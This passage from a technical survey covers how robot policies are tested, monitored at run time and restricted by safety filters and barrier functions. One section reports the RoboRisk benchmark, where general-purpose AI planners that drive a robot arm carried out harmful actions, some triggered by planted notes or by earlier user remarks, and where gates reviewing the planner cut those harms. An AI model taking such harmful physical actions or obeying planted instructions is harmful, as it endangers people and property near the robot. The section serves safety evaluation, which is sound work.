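The last column measures how well the search works, so it shouldn't be read as the policy's failure rate. Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped" to 34.7%, but the policy was the same and only the mix of scenes changed. The column also shows the result from the best of four search variants for each policy, which slightly overstates how well the method works.

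A robot can complete a task but violate a safety requirement along the way, for example by touching a bowl with a gripper contaminated by raw meat before putting it in the right place. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write ten such requirements in a version of LTL for finite runs and check seven robot policies against them on up to 90 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. They find that successful runs could still contain violations, and that a policy with a higher success rate was not necessarily safer.

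The main measure divides the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a violation was possible. If one policy grasps 10 objects and drops 2, while another grasps 100 and drops 10, the second drops more objects but grasps more safely. Without this correction, a policy that rarely picks anything up would look safe.

### Counting successes on physical robots

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, and evaluations commonly use 10 to 60 trials per setting. Such small samples leave wide margins of error. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for the true success rate after ten trials, which run from 24% to 76% for five successes and from 72% to 100% for ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task for claims about individual tasks, which narrows the margin to about ten percentage points either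 way.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one, since both results are uncertain. According to *Physical AI* (2026), an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 trials of each policy at the 5% significance level.

Running 50 trials, testing for a difference, and adding another 50 if the result is inconclusive can save trials, but it raises the false-alarm rate because each test is another chance to find a difference that doesn't exist. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, a second look after doubling the data raises the rate to about 8%, and more looks raise it further. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP that avoids this problem. STEP spreads the 5% false-alarm allowance over all the planned looks, so the evaluator can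 check after every pair of trials and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

| Comparison on a physical robot | Success rates | Trials of each available | Trials of each that STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Carrot on a plate, two shares of trials with distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
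| Carrot on a plate, Octo-Base and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The ranges reflect different limits on the total number of trials, and the evaluator must set this limit in advance. By the formula that gave 356, detecting the gap between 68% and 76% would take about 490 trials of each policy. Many published improvements are no larger than this 8-point gap.

A finer score can save trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, award partial credit for completed subtasks and keep a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$ between 0 and 1, they update it:

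$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big),$$

where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and declare the new policy better with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With $\xi = 0.5$, eight clear wins in a row are enough, because $1.5^8$ is about 26.

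On five tasks from an earlier robot study, the method needed 286 physical trials, compared with 376 for STEP using only success or failure and 500 for the original fixed batches. However, the method compares policies by partial credit, and a policy that completes more subtasks on average may not finish the whole task more often.

Those tasks came from one of the most careful physical evaluations so far, by the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports 1,800 real-world trials that tested whether a policy does better at one task if it is first trained on many. Trials were randomised and blind, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, or 200 in simulation. Policies first trained on many tasks did significantly better than single-task policies on 3 of 16 simulated tasks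 from the training set under normal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 under altered conditions.

Large samples also revealed odd failures. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs. In 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting pose, which did not happen under the altered conditions.

Each interval in that study describes a single trained network and doesn't account for variation between training runs. The study also used deliberately hard tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The results therefore rank policies well but give little indication of how often a deployed robot would fail.

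Running more trials does not correct a flawed test. In a simulated benchmark described in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), 5 of 200 scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.

The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. The towel comparison repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so it is most informative about those five. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. The relevant count is the number of objects, so a hundred successful grasps of four new mugs, for example, count as four examples.

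## Monitoring and overriding the policy at run time

A policy can pass thousands of tests and still fail in use, and the test results don't show when it will fail. A monitor can detect such a failure as it happens, but by then the robot is already moving.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trajectory

The robustness of an STL formula depends on the whole trajectory, but at run time a monitor has only the part recorded so far. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) therefore computes an interval that contains the robustness for every possible continuation. A measured value counts as an interval of zero width, and a future value gets the full range that the signal can take. The usual rules then apply to both ends, so the interval for "always" runs from the minimum of the lower ends to the minimum of the upper ends.

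If the whole interval is above zero, the robot has satisfied the formula whatever happens next, and if it is all below zero, the robot has violated the formula. Otherwise there is no verdict yet, and *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives this case a third value, "unknown".

The cart's requirement is $G_{[0,10]}(d \geq 0)$, and the monitor in this example knows in advance only that $d$ lies between −1 and 5 m. One second after a start at 2.2 m/s, the cart is 0.88 m from the wall, so the smallest value of $d$ over the ten seconds must lie between −1 and 0.88 m. The upper end of this interval falls as the cart approaches the wall, while the lower end stays at −1 until the ten seconds are over. The monitor can therefore report a violation at any moment but can report success only at the end. For the requirement "nearly stopped at some time within three seconds",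 it can report success at any moment but can report a violation only when the three seconds are over.

Nested formulas can take even longer to decide. Suppose that for ten seconds, whenever a person comes near, the robot must slow down within two seconds. If a person comes near at 9.5 seconds, the robot has until 11.5 seconds to slow down, so the verdict can stay open after the ten seconds end.

Deshmukh and colleagues used the same algorithm to stop each simulation once its verdict was settled, which saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most experiments.

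An exact monitor of a safety requirement, however, cannot warn of a violation before it happens. At 2.2 m/s, the upper end of the interval drops below zero only when the cart hits the wall, 1.93 seconds after the start. An earlier alarm requires predicting the collision.

### Turning forecast errors into an alarm threshold

Forecasts can be wrong, so the monitor needs a margin. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, set the margin from past errors:

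1. Train a predictor on recorded runs.
2. Take $K$ other runs for calibration. Cut each one off at time $t$, forecast the rest, and compute the predicted robustness $\hat\rho$.
3. Record the error $R = \hat\rho - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the run's actual robustness. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort the errors and let $C$ be the $p$-th smallest, with $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
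5. On a new run, raise an alarm at time $t$ unless $\hat\rho > C$.

The technique is called conformal prediction, and its proof is short. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the ranking, so it exceeds $C$ with probability at most $\delta$. If it doesn't exceed $C$ and the monitor is silent, then $\rho \geq \hat\rho - C > 0$ and the run satisfies the formula. Therefore

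$$P(\text{no alarm and a violation}) \leq \delta.$$

This holds for any predictor, including a bad one, which simply produces a large $C$ and many false alarms.

With 99 calibration runs and $\delta = 5\%$, $C$ is the 95th smallest error. Suppose this is 0.12 m for the cart, and the monitor makes its forecast when braking begins. For a cart moving at 2.2 m/s, it might predict a clearance of 0.05 m when the true clearance is −0.01 m. The forecast is wrong but still below 0.12 m, so the alarm comes 1.25 seconds before the crash. A cart at 2.12 m/s would stop 0.10 m from the wall, so even a perfect forecast would cause a false alarm.

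The 5% limits the share of all runs that end in an unannounced violation, not the share of violations that the monitor misses. If only 2% of runs violate the requirement, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the bound. The bound also applies only to a check at one time fixed in advance. If an operator keeps checking and relies on the first check that raises no alarm, the 5% no longer applies, because the operator is selecting the most optimistic forecast.

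Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They calibrated it on 5,680 runs with $\delta = 5\%$. The error was at most $C$ in 96 of 100 test runs, and the aircraft met the requirement in every run where the monitor raised no alarm. For a simulated car in a long left turn, they had only 200 calibration runs, and the error was at most $C$ in 95 of 100 tests for each of two controllers. With one controller, the car left the permitted part of the lane in one run where the monitor raised no alarm.

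A variant puts a margin around every predicted state and then computes the worst robustness within those margins. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but it has to divide $\delta$ among all the future steps. With $\delta = 5\%$ and the F-16's 200 steps, each step gets 0.025%, so a finite margin requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

### When deployment differs from calibration

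The proof assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $K+1$ runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. It may not hold if the policy is retrained, the floor is different or the calibration runs come from a simulator.

Worn brakes on the cart would break it. Suppose they slow the cart at 1.4 m/s² instead of 1.6, and the cart approaches the wall at 2.08 m/s. The predictor still predicts a clearance of 0.15 m, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm and the cart hits the wall. New calibration runs with the worn brakes would have raised the threshold.

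*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a guarantee under such changes by assuming a limit on their size. One measure of size it allows is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If that distance is at most 3%, an engineer who wants a miss bound of 5% on the robot calibrates for 2% in the simulator. If the distance could be 5% or more, no calibration gives a 5% bound. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is often not known exactly beforehand, in which case it serves as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

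Exchangeability also guarantees only an average rate. The fastest carts may have the largest forecast errors, so their rate can be much higher than 5% even when the rate over all speeds is 5%.

### Monitors that learn what failure looks like

The monitors so far need a formula and a measured value for each quantity in it. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy often has neither, so its monitors use implicit criteria like those described earlier, such as failure labels and unfamiliar states. A detector of unfamiliar states can be trained without examples of failure, but it can wrongly flag a new task as a failure. Other monitors use signals from the policy itself. Some compare several proposed actions, or successive plans, and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Others use a small network to read the policy's internal activations, which the policy computes anyway.

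A monitor can combine several signals. *SAFE* (2025), which is unrelated to the crash-reconstruction system of the same name, presents a detector that learns from failure labels and internal features. A small network turns the policy's last-layer activations into a failure score in less than a millisecond per step. Training requires one label per run and no record of when the failure began.

The experiments covered three VLA policies in simulation and one on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real tasks. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On tasks left out of training, the better version of the detector averaged 78% in simulation but reached only 64% on the real arm. It reached 87% on real tasks included in training. RND, which detects unfamiliar activations, scored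 46% on the real tasks left out of training.

*SAFE* also sets its threshold with conformal prediction, but it calibrates only on successful runs. The threshold therefore limits false alarms but does not bound missed failures. Even the false-alarm limit failed on three of the five benchmarks, because unfamiliar tasks are not exchangeable with familiar ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses how to keep such detectors reliable when deployment conditions change.

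In one simulated setting, with the false-alarm limit at 15%, *SAFE* flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score must have depended mostly on the scene or the instruction. Such a warning is useful for declining a task, but detecting a slipped grasp is a different ability.

### How early the alarms come

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fit a linear function to the activations of the VLA policy π0.5 to estimate the fraction of the task remaining. Training requires no failed runs. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls far enough behind the average successful run. For example, if successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60, so an estimate of 70% puts the robot 30 percentage points behind.

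The simulated test had six tasks and 600 runs, half of which failed. The table gives the share of failures detected by the time an episode reaches each point, with thresholds that allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The version tested here was fine-tuned on successes and failures.

| Detector | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average point of detection |
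|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% |
| SAFE, feedforward network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

Each of these detectors had caught less than 40% of failures halfway through the episode. The table gives detection times from the start of the episode, not relative to the failure, so it doesn't show how much warning anyone would get, and an alarm may come after the failure.

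The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the policy fails. If the policy failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, Progress Probes would catch 64 of the failures and interrupt 45 successful runs, so about 41% of its alarms would be false.

On a real arm, Progress Probes had the best average AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones, 0.78 over six tasks. The results for single tasks are unreliable. Each task had only 20 test runs, and the AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.26 when the training data included that task and 0.84 when it did not.

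### Checking actions before the robot takes them

A monitor can also judge a proposed action before the robot executes it. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores each chunk of five actions. If the score is too low, the policy proposes another chunk, up to five chunks in total. On test data, the checker caught 98% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. Each check took about 184 milliseconds.

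"Invalid" here means that a value network from reinforcement learning rated the chunk poorly, so the 98% measures agreement with that network, not the share of accidents prevented. About 5% of the chunks in the collected data were invalid. At that rate, roughly half of the rejected chunks would be valid.

The check raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6% over four suites of simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes each. Choosing at random among several proposals brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the checker's choices. The check also raised the computing time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. *WAtcher* (2026) adds a forecast to this kind of check: its policy predicts the camera frames that would follow each candidate chunk, and a separate component scores the risk from those frames.

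Some robots now take their actions directly from a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the RoboRisk benchmark to test them, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others become dangerous because of the route, an unexpected event, a planted note or something the user said earlier. The benchmark also counts actions that are likely to cause harm, such as carrying milk over a power strip.

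The LEASH safeguard puts three gates around the planner. The task gate reviews the instruction, the action gate reviews each proposed action, and the commit gate reviews each gripper opening or pour. A fast decision model scores each request together with current camera images. Only the task gate can end the task. If either of the other gates rejects a request, the planner has to propose something else.

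| Planner | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Safe success in simulation, without and with | Harmful physical runs out of 13, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 79.0%, 80.8% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 72.1%, 78.6% | 5, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | 23.2%, 51.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 75.0%, 79.7% | 2, 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3, 0 |
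| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10, 5 |

The simulated results are substantial, with 276 runs per entry. The physical results are much weaker because each task was run only once. Thirteen runs without harm are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of up to 21%. The four planners that caused no physical harm also completed neither of the two tasks involving a person, played by a mannequin. Without LEASH, they had declined both tasks without moving the arm.

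It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gates, because LEASH gives the planner a written safety policy as well, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and the stronger planners refused the rest themselves. For those planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that the other two gates approved were safe, but such planners rarely propose unsafe actions. Nobody can score the rejected actions this way, because the robot never carried them out.

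The extra time was only about 1.7% for the two strongest GPT planners, but it depends on the decision model. A general-purpose model had needed about 20 seconds per check.

### Detection needs a safe fallback

A monitor's alarm protects no one unless a safe action follows. *SAFE* proposes aborting the task or letting a human take over. A remote operator who needs two seconds to react can't help a cart that will crash in 1.25 seconds. Stopping is safe for the cart, but it may not be for a legged robot in mid-stride or an arm tilting a pan of hot oil. Pre-VLA has no safe stop, so if all five candidates fail the check, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value.

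A safety filter passes the policy's action through if it is acceptable and otherwise replaces it with a fallback. The simplest version switches to a backup controller. Before each step, the filter checks that the backup could still keep the robot safe after the policy's action. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the robot safe.

For the cart, the backup is full braking, and the monitor checks whether the Hamilton-Jacobi value $B = d - v^2/4$ is still positive. From 2.2 m/s, the backup therefore takes control 5 cm from the wall and stops the cart exactly at the wall.

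A barrier-function filter makes gradual corrections instead. At each moment it chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's:

$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in U} |u' - \pi(x)|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B \cdot f(x,u') \geq -\alpha B(x).$$

For the cart, the filter brakes at the policy's rate or at $2 - 2\alpha B/v$, whichever is greater. At the start, with $d = 3$ m, $v = 2.2$ m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, $B$ is 1.79 m, so the filter already brakes the cart at 0.37 m/s², although the policy would still let it coast.

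| Rule, for a start at 2.2 m/s | Distance at which it first acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when $d$ drops below 0 | 0 m | Hits the wall at 0.2 m/s |
| Full braking when $B$ reaches 0 | 0.05 m | Stops at the wall |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.11 m | Stops less than 1 mm away |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.31 m | Stops 0.27 m away |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 3 m | Stops 0.67 m away |

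Late intervention keeps the policy in control for longest, but it depends on everything working perfectly. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 1 cm, the switching rule acts only when the cart reaches the wall. If the brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, the cart hits the wall at 0.13 m/s.

Intervening early leaves room for such errors but also changes runs that would have been safe without it. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter changes every run that starts above 1.16 m/s, although the policy on its own is safe up to 2.19 m/s. The right setting depends on the sensors, the brakes, and how much an unnecessary slowdown matters.

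### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive filter solves a short planning problem at every step. It looks for a trajectory that stays close to what the policy intends and obeys all the constraints, then applies the first action. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) contrasts this approach with Hamilton-Jacobi and barrier-function filters. A predictive filter needs neither a grid nor a barrier function, but it has to solve an optimisation problem while the robot moves.

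A plan can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the cart is 1.15 m from the wall at 2.2 m/s, and the filter plans only half a second ahead. Full braking for that time leaves the cart 0.30 m from the wall, so the plan breaks no constraint. But the cart is still moving at 1.2 m/s and needs another 0.36 m to stop. Requiring every plan to end at rest, or in some other state known to be safe, prevents this. Jun and Joa impose no such condition, but the car in their simulation can drop to zero speed in a single step, so it can always stop.

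Their tests also show that a filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing its task. A learned policy steered a simulated car towards one of four parking places, and in half of the 100 scenarios a wall blocked the side that the policy preferred. With a two-second horizon, a standard filter that follows only the policy's preferred route avoided the wall but stopped the car before it could park in all 50 blocked scenarios. Jun and Joa's filter considers all four routes together and parked the car in 99 of the 100 scenarios, without collisions.

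They also prove an upper bound on how much the filter can reduce the reward. The bound is proportional to the square root of the largest divergence between the filtered and unfiltered policies, and to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the second factor is 10,000, so the bound is not very informative unless the filter hardly changes the policy.

### Training a policy together with its filter

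A policy trained without the filter keeps proposing actions that the filter then changes, and *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one reason why filtered robots behave too cautiously. The paper proposes using the filter during training. A barrier-function filter corrects the policy's actions in simulation, and the reward also favours actions that satisfy the barrier condition. The cart's policy could then learn to start braking earlier when the cart approaches quickly.

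The trained policy then runs without a filter. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Removing the filter saves computation and avoids conflicts between filter and policy, but it removes the guarantee, because nothing on the robot corrects unsafe proposals as the filter did during training. The network has learned to imitate safe behaviour in the situations it met, so the evidence for its safety is again a set of successful trials. To retain the guarantee, an engineer could keep the filter on as a backup, which a well-trained policy should rarely trigger.

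## How results of one method become inputs to another

Every method that we have applied to the cart uses the same number in some form. For a moving cart in state $(d, v)$, the smallest distance to the wall that it will reach under its policy is

$$D(d,v) = \min(d,\,1.5) - \frac{v^2}{3.2}.$$

| Method | What $D$ is there | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one trajectory | The robustness of "always $d \geq 0$" | One simulation |
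| Hamilton-Jacobi analysis of a fixed policy | The value function | The value at every state |
| Certificate functions | A barrier function, if positive at every start | A proof that it meets the barrier conditions at every state |
| Falsification | The score to minimise | A search over starts |
| Monitoring | The number to compare with a threshold | A forecast and a margin for its error |

Some connections between methods are theorems, which carry a guarantee from one method to another. In others, one program's output becomes another's input, and the guarantee depends on how the programs are joined. Using the same quantity in two methods does not by itself transfer a guarantee. If the lowest score a falsifier finds is 0.25 m, for example, starting states it did not try could still score lower.

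### Robustness as a value function

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a formula at a state as the highest robustness that any sequence of actions can achieve from there, which links robustness to Hamilton-Jacobi values by definition. For "always $d \geq 0$", robustness is the minimum of $d$ over time, so the formula's value is the Hamilton-Jacobi value without a disturbance. If the policy is fixed, each state has only one trajectory, and the value is that trajectory's robustness. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same link to compute the value function of a formula with time bounds by splitting the problem into simpler ones.

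Splitting a formula is easy only when the policy is fixed. Starting at 2 m/s, the cart clears the wall by 0.25 m and meets its three-second stopping deadline with robustness 0.1, so the two requirements together have robustness 0.1, the smaller of the two values. When the robot can choose its actions, the best trajectory for one requirement may be bad for the other. For example, a robot with enough battery for one trip can reach either office 1 or office 2, but not both.

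An exact value function can also produce a useless policy. Suppose a robot can enter its dock at any step and must do so eventually. Waiting one step leaves the dock reachable, so "wait" has the same value as "enter". A policy that always picks a highest-valued action may therefore wait forever. To prevent this, So and colleagues use a timer, set to the shortest deadline that still allows the best score.

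They also use these values to filter another policy's actions. On a small Crazyflie drone, a filter for the safety part of the task kept the drone safe but let it violate the full specification. With a filter for the whole formula, the drone satisfied that specification.

### One recursion behind barriers and finite models

When disturbances are random, the natural measure of safety is the probability that the system leaves the safe set. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that barrier functions and finite abstractions both approximate this probability through the same recursion.

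Fix the policy, a safe set $S$ and a horizon of $H$ steps. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that a robot in state $x$ at step $k$ is outside $S$ at that step or at any later one up to $H$. At the last step, $V_H$ is 1 outside $S$ and 0 inside. For earlier steps,

$$V_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \notin S, \\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,V_{k+1}(x')\,] & \text{if } x \in S, \end{cases}$$

where $x'$ is the random next state. The probability of staying safe from $x_0$ is $1 - V_0(x_0)$. An exact solution needs an expectation at each of infinitely many states, so both methods compute an upper bound on $V_0$ instead.

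A stochastic barrier function $B$ is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 outside $S$. Low values are now the safe ones, the reverse of the sign convention for the cart. The bound uses two numbers:

- $\eta$ is the largest value of $B$ at any starting state.
- $\beta \geq 0$ is a limit on how much $B$ can rise on average in one step, so $\mathbb{E}[B(x')] - B(x) \leq \beta$ for every $x$ in $S$.

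The claim is that $V_k(x) \leq B(x) + (H-k)\beta$ at every step. It holds at step $H$, because $B$ is at least 1 outside $S$ and at least 0 inside. If it holds at step $k+1$, then for any $x$ in $S$,

$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[B(x')] + (H-k-1)\beta \;\leq\; B(x) + (H-k)\beta.$$

Outside $S$, $V_k$ is 1 and $B$ is at least 1, so the claim holds there too. Setting $k = 0$ gives

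$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \;\geq\; 1 - (\eta + \beta H).$$

A finite abstraction replaces $V_k$ with a function that is constant on each cell. Let $T(j \mid x)$ be the probability of moving from $x$ into cell $j$, and treat the unsafe region as one more cell, whose value is always 1. Every safe cell has the value 0 at step $H$, and before that

$$p_{k,i} = \max_{x \in \text{cell } i}\; \sum_j p_{k+1,j}\, T(j \mid x).$$

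Taking the worst state in each cell keeps $p_k$ at or above $V_k$. The interval MDPs described earlier loosen this upper bound a little further because they bound each transition probability separately.

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the abstraction's bound converges to the true probability as a uniform grid gets finer, provided the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. If the method also chooses the actions, the bound converges to the best achievable safety probability. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, their proof uses a number of cells proportional to $(H/\varepsilon)^n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. Barrier functions of this kind don't have this guarantee. A single $\beta$ has to cover the whole safe set, and the bound adds it at every step, wherever the robot is.

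Their example is a point on a line that moves at each step by random noise with standard deviation 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps.

| Method | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Barrier: 1 outside the safe set, 0 inside | 0 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
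| Barrier: polynomial of degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| Barrier: neural network, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 0.802 |
| Abstraction: 20 cells, each 0.1 wide | 0.75 |
| Abstraction: 100 cells, each 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The first barrier is the indicator function of the unsafe set. It equals $V_H$ and has $\eta = 0$, but a point at the edge of the safe set leaves the set half the time, so $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula then gives $1 - 10 \times 0.5 = -4$, which is no guarantee. A good barrier rises gradually towards the edge, which increases $\eta$ but greatly reduces $\beta$.

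The entry for degree 2 is misleading. The function $B(x) = x^2$ is a valid barrier, and the noise raises its average by $0.1^2 = 0.01$ per step, so $\beta = 0.01$. With $\eta = 0.25^2 = 0.0625$, the guarantee is $1 - (0.0625 + 0.1) = 0.8375$, better than the table's result for degree 4. The 0.001 listed for degree 2 must therefore come from the optimisation procedure, not from a limit of quadratic functions.

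Most of the barriers give higher bounds than the coarse grid. The fine grid gives the highest bound, but a grid that fine is practical only in low dimensions. Since both methods give lower bounds on the same probability, an engineer can run both and use the higher one.

### From value function to barrier function

A Hamilton-Jacobi value function is almost a control barrier function. Wherever it is differentiable, some action keeps it from falling, which is more than the barrier condition requires. But a controller that never lets the value fall is too cautious. The cart's value is $d - v^2/4$, and only full braking keeps it from falling, so such a controller would brake fully at any distance from the wall.

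Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, build the permitted decay into the value function. Without a disturbance, their definition is

$$V_\gamma(x,t) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{s \in [t,T]}\; e^{\gamma(s-t)}\, l(x(s)),$$

where $l$ is the signed distance to the unsafe region, $T$ is the horizon and $\gamma \geq 0$ sets the decay rate. The exponential factor makes small distances in the future count for less. After the robot has followed its best actions for a short time $\delta$, the minimum covers fewer moments, and each remaining factor has shrunk by $e^{-\gamma\delta}$. Therefore

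$$V_\gamma(x(t+\delta),\, t+\delta) \;\geq\; e^{-\gamma\delta}\, V_\gamma(x,t),$$

which is the barrier condition with $\alpha = \gamma$. The factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of a distance, and the safe set is the same for every $\gamma$. Choi and colleagues prove both properties with disturbances included, so this connection is a theorem.

For the cart at 2 m/s with $\gamma = 1$ per second, $V_\gamma$ equals the current distance to the wall when that distance is at least 2 m, and the filter allows any action. When the cart is closer, the filter requires full braking. In a simulation by Choi and colleagues, a simple vehicle likewise became less cautious as $\gamma$ rose, and it reached its target with $\gamma = 0.5$.

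The guarantee holds only up to the horizon, and extending the horizon to infinity can make the value function discontinuous. Suppose the model cart comes to rest 1 cm beyond the wall. With $\gamma = 1$, its value is about −220 m for a 10-second horizon and almost −5 million m for a 20-second one. A cart that stops exactly at the wall has a value of 0, so in the limit the function jumps from 0 to minus infinity. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, add that the infinite-horizon equation can have several solutions, and a numerical solver may find the wrong one.

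They address this with forward reachability, computing the states that a robot can reach only by passing through a given starting set. The resulting value function is bounded, continuous and unique. It may still have kinks, but they prove that any smooth function that satisfies a one-sided version of the equation is a valid control barrier function.

Kinks matter because a barrier filter uses the gradient to decide which actions to allow. Exact value functions often have kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. Another option, used by Borquez and colleagues, is to build smooth filters from a Hamilton-Jacobi value function without first constructing a barrier function.

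### Reachability Barrier Networks

In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to approximate $V_\gamma$. They adapt DeepReach, which trains a network directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Sine activations make the network smooth, and it takes $\gamma$ as an extra input, so an operator can adjust the filter's caution without retraining. After training, they use conformal prediction on 3 million simulated starts to set a margin, which they subtract from the learned value.

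For a simulated car with three state variables, the learned safe set overlapped the grid solution by 97–98% across $\gamma$ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Three cars that must avoid each other have nine state variables, too many for a grid, so Kim and colleagues instead compared the network with a neural barrier function trained directly on the barrier conditions.

| Function used in the filter | Starts it called safe that led to a collision | Starts it called unsafe that did not |
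|---|---|---|
| Neural barrier function | 28–31% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Reachability Barrier Network | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
| The same network with the margin | 0% | 7–16% |

The percentages are shares of all the starts tested. The margin removed every dangerous error in this test, but it also rejected many safe starts.

Kim and colleagues also drove three small wheeled robots for five minutes at each setting. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the goals reached from 12.6 to 29.2 per minute, with 0.2 collisions per minute inside the region covered by training. The paper's headline claim is that its method averaged 5.5 times fewer collisions than the neural barrier function and reached 1.9 times as many goals. But those ratios match the results for $\gamma = 1$, where the collision rates of 0.8 and 4.4 per minute correspond to 4 and 22 collisions. Averaged over all three settings, the ratios are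 about 8.8 and 1.5.

The theorem about $V_\gamma$ applies to the exact function, so although the combination works with a learned network, the evidence for the network is statistical. The network was trained over a horizon of only one second, while each robot trial lasted a minute. Dallas and colleagues use the same kind of learned function to protect a human driver in a racing car, and their filter takes about 3 milliseconds per decision.

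### Barrier functions from a policy's own simulations

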